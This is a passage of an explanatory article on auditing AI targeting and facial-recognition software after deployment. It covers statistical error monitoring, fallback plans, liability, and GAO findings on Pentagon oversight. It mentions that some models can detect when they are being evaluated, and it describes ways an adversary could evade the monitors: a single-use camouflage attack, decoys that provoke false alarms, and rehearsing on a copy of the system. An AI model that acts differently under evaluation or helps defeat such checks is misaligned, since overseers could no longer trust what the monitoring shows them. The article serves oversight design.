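The outcome column is the hardest to fill, because security units often learn the truth about a case late or never. One remedy is for the unit to draw some cases at random each day and give them to an auditor who has more time than the original reviewer and more evidence, such as footage of where the truck parked that night.

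The auditor can't drop the cases that stay unclear. Suppose a sample of 500 contains four errors and 20 cases that nobody can settle. The error rate is then between 0.8% and 4.8%, depending on how many of the 20 are errors. If the unit's limit is 2%, it can't tell whether the software has exceeded it, and it needs better evidence on the unclear cases before it needs a bigger sample.

The sample must also include cases the software didn't flag, because misses don't appear in a record of alerts. Essex Police reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts by its live facial recognition cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. But in the University of Cambridge trial, the system missed about half of the people on the watchlist.

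Finding misses by random sampling takes many checks. If one unflagged vehicle in 1,000 is an army truck, a random sample of 300 unflagged vehicles will contain no army trucks about three times in four. Auditors can sample vehicles that scored just below the threshold at a higher rate, as long as they weight the results to correct for it. If they check one in ten of those vehicles and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss they find counts as ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second.

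Planted test cases give results the same day. A unit can drive its own trucks past the drone in the enemy's current paint and see whether the software flags them. It can also run the same stored cases every week, so that a sudden change in the answers reveals a model change the supplier hasn't announced. The US General Services Administration does something similar with commercial chatbots, repeatedly running leading models through the same tests, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). However, staff can plant only the tricks they have thought of. Rao and colleagues add that some models have been able to detect when they are being evaluated, so a planted document has to look like the routine ones.

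Another quick check is to compare the system with a separate source. If a camera system is wrong 1% of the time and a heat sensor 2%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 3% of vehicles. If that figure doubles, something has changed, and staff can start investigating before they know which of the two is wrong. This check won't catch an opponent who fools both at once.

### A running score

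Suppose a unit approved its software at an error rate of 0.5% and will withdraw it at 2%. Chance alone produces bad weeks, so a manager who acts on every one will keep switching off good software, while one who waits for a year of data will leave bad software running. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, deals with this by updating a score after each checked case. The score rises or falls according to how much likelier the result is at a 2% error rate than at 0.5%:

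error: ln(0.02 / 0.005) = ln 4 = +1.39

correct: ln(0.98 / 0.995) = −0.015

The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln 19, or about 2.94. At that point the record is 19 times as likely with an error rate of 2% as with one of 0.5%. The 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05, which comes from accepting about a 5% chance of a false alarm and about a 5% chance of missing the higher error rate.

Three errors in the first 80 checked cases are enough:

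3 × 1.39 − 77 × 0.015 = 4.17 − 1.16 = 3.01

Two errors are never enough to set off the alarm, even back to back, because they add only 2.78 to the score. If the third error comes at case 90, the score reaches about 2.84, which is still too low, so checking continues. If the software's error rate stays at 0.5%, the chance that it will ever set off the alarm is at most one in 19.

The test needs one change if it is used for months. Correct cases keep lowering the score, so after 1,000 cases at a 0.5% error rate it would average about −8. If the error rate then rose to 2%, the score would take roughly another 900 checked cases to reach the alarm. The usual fix is to keep the score from falling below zero. An alarm then takes about 200 checked cases on average once the error rate is 2%, regardless of the earlier record. However, the one-in-19 guarantee no longer holds, and sound software will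 set off a false alarm about once in every 3,400 checked cases.

The faster staff check recommendations, the less harm occurs before the alarm. If the software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and staff check 20, checking those 200 cases takes ten days, during which the software makes about 200 wrong recommendations. Checking 100 a day cuts that to about 40. If the answers arrive a month late, the software makes about 600 more errors before the alarm.

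### The attacker who waits

The score detects a rise in the average error rate, so it can miss an opponent who saves an attack for a single use. An army could find a paint scheme that hides its trucks from the software, leave it unused for a year, and apply it to one convoy on the night of an offensive. If the software made 250,000 recommendations that year, missing the convoy would raise its error rate from 0.5% to 0.5004%. With one case in 50 checked, there is a 98% chance that no auditor will check that case. Even if one does, the convoy will already have arrived, and a single error moves the score less than halfway to the alarm.

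Where one mistake is irreversible, making the alarm more sensitive doesn't help, since even an alarm at the first error would come too late. A bad record is a good reason to withdraw trust, but even a clean record can't justify letting software make these decisions alone, because each one needs separate evidence.

Staff can still look for signs that an opponent is preparing an attack. An opponent who rehearses on the real system may leave traces, such as the same truck passing the same camera in four colours in a week, but one who rehearses on a copy of the system leaves none.

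An adversary can use crude decoys to set off the alarm on purpose, and the decoys can also lead analysts to turn the labels off. This does less damage if the unit can work for a while without the software.

### After the alarm

One participant in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The unit needs that plan before the first alarm, because afterwards people may have a reason to argue about whether the alarm is real.

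The plan has to name a fallback that staff have practised. An army corps that relies on Maven to run its targeting with about 20 people can't return to the old method at the old pace, so its fallback is mostly a shorter target list, and the commander should decide in advance which targets to drop. Working one shift a month without the software's labels would keep up the analysts' skills. It would also show how often they make mistakes without the software, whose error rate has to be lower than theirs.

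The unit doesn't always need to switch the labels off everywhere. If all three errors came from one of four equally busy regions, which would happen by chance only one time in 16, the unit could turn the labels off there and keep them elsewhere. It would need to check the other regions more often, because the errors may have appeared in that region first.

Staff should test the repaired software before it returns to use, and test it again after every routine update, because the earlier accuracy record is for a different model. By the rule of three, about 600 checked cases without an error are needed to support an error rate below 0.5%. At 20 cases a day that takes a month, and the supplier may have released another version by then. It is quicker to run both versions on several thousand stored cases and check only those where they disagree. If they differ on 50 of 5,000, checking those 50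 is enough to show which version does better on the stored set. It does not show how either version handles changes since those cases were collected, such as new paint.

Essex Police went through most of this sequence after pausing its cameras. Wilding and Booth quote the force as saying it worked with the supplier to review the results and seek an update, then asked academics for a further assessment. The force last deployed the cameras on 26 August 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, audited the force that November and said it must "reduce the risks" before resuming, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*.

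The evidence for resuming was mixed. In a National Physical Laboratory test published in March 2026, the supplier's software identified 89% of the people on the watchlist, with no statistically significant differences between groups. In the Cambridge trial it had identified 50.7%, and four of the six people it misidentified were Black, though Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. The laboratory may have tested a newer version, but it also used its standard dataset, whereas the Cambridge trial had actors walk past police vans in a town centre. Only a repeat of the street trial would show how much the update helped. The force said it was confident without naming an error rate that the updated system had to meet.

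An organisation that depends on a system and also decides whether to withdraw it can overrule warnings about it. British police chiefs did so when they abandoned the higher match threshold for database searches, as Wilding and Boffey reported. The ICO heard about the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after the chiefs learned of it, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, one regulator describes police accuracy claims in England and Wales as "marking their own homework". An agency can keep the power to overrule a warning in an emergency and still be required to report each use of that power to someone outside the agency within days. The ICO also wants every force to test routinely for bias,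 including bias in who is on the watchlist, which no software update can correct (ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026)).

After someone has been harmed, an inquiry has to reconstruct what the reviewer saw. That requires the log and a working copy of the model version used at the time, so contracts for supplier-hosted software should require the supplier to keep old versions. The unit under investigation should not control the log. With these records, investigators could quickly establish whether Maven proposed the school in Minab as a target or only passed on an old entry.

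### Who answers for bad data

The company that supplied the software, the agency that owns the database and the officers who used the result could each have caught a false entry like the one for Minab. Palantir says the software supplier isn't responsible.

There is a case for making suppliers pay for errors, since they design the software, profit from it, and would then have a strong reason to prevent mistakes. But a supplier can't know that a building in another country has become a school, and it may not have clearance to see the building's file. A company that had to pay for its customer's bad records would charge heavily for the risk or insist on controlling how the customer uses the product.

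Putting the whole burden on the user is simpler and matches the law of armed conflict, which holds commanders responsible for verifying their targets. But a commander with 1,000 targets and a few days can't reinvestigate every entry, and punishing that commander for a bad entry leaves it in place for the next commander.

It makes more sense for each party to answer for the faults it can find. The user answers for the decision to act and for looking at the evidence available that day. The data owner answers for the entry, including its age and any correction that never reached it. The supplier answers for the model's measured error rate, for announcing changes to the model, and for any warning or block it agreed to build in, such as a block on seven-year-old records. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information, so the contract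 must also specify who tells whom about an error.

Contracts often don't let agencies enforce performance requirements or require testing after the award. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. GAO reports that officials later found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and are now adding performance requirements before they award the next contracts. The US disaster agency FEMA bought software for planning against natural hazards through an existing contract because a new one would have missed its deadlines. Under the existing contract, FEMA couldn't require the supplier to test the software after the award.

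### What the auditors found at the Pentagon

The best public evidence on whether anyone monitors military AI is a GAO audit published on 14 October 2026. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the US defence department about one AI project each, including tools that identify targets. Seven officials said somebody would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know.

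The survey ran from June to August 2025, and its ten projects can't show how common the problem is across the department, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Even a random sample of ten would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An official who doesn't know whether a project has a monitoring plan may still work on one that does. Not knowing is hard to excuse for a targeting tool, though, because the people who build it have to provide the logs that monitoring depends on. Nine of the ten projects had, however, set up oversight bodies or begun to.

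In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had only three of its ten posts filled, or one person for every 126 AI uses the department had counted. The individual services and agencies are supposed to do most of the work themselves, however. In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete.

A working council meant to help the services share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that more collaboration could have eased. The council still has no charter setting out its duties or how often it meets. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said the department suffered from "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

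The Pentagon agreed with both of the auditors' recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. By 22 October it had done neither, according to KJZZ. Officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured. The auditors also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations, including one to define each organisation's responsibilities in AI work.

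The same office leads both AI adoption and AI oversight, and its instructions favour adoption. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument is about how soon to field a system, but monitoring starts after fielding and needn't delay it. An agency that fields software early, with less testing, also has more errors left to find.
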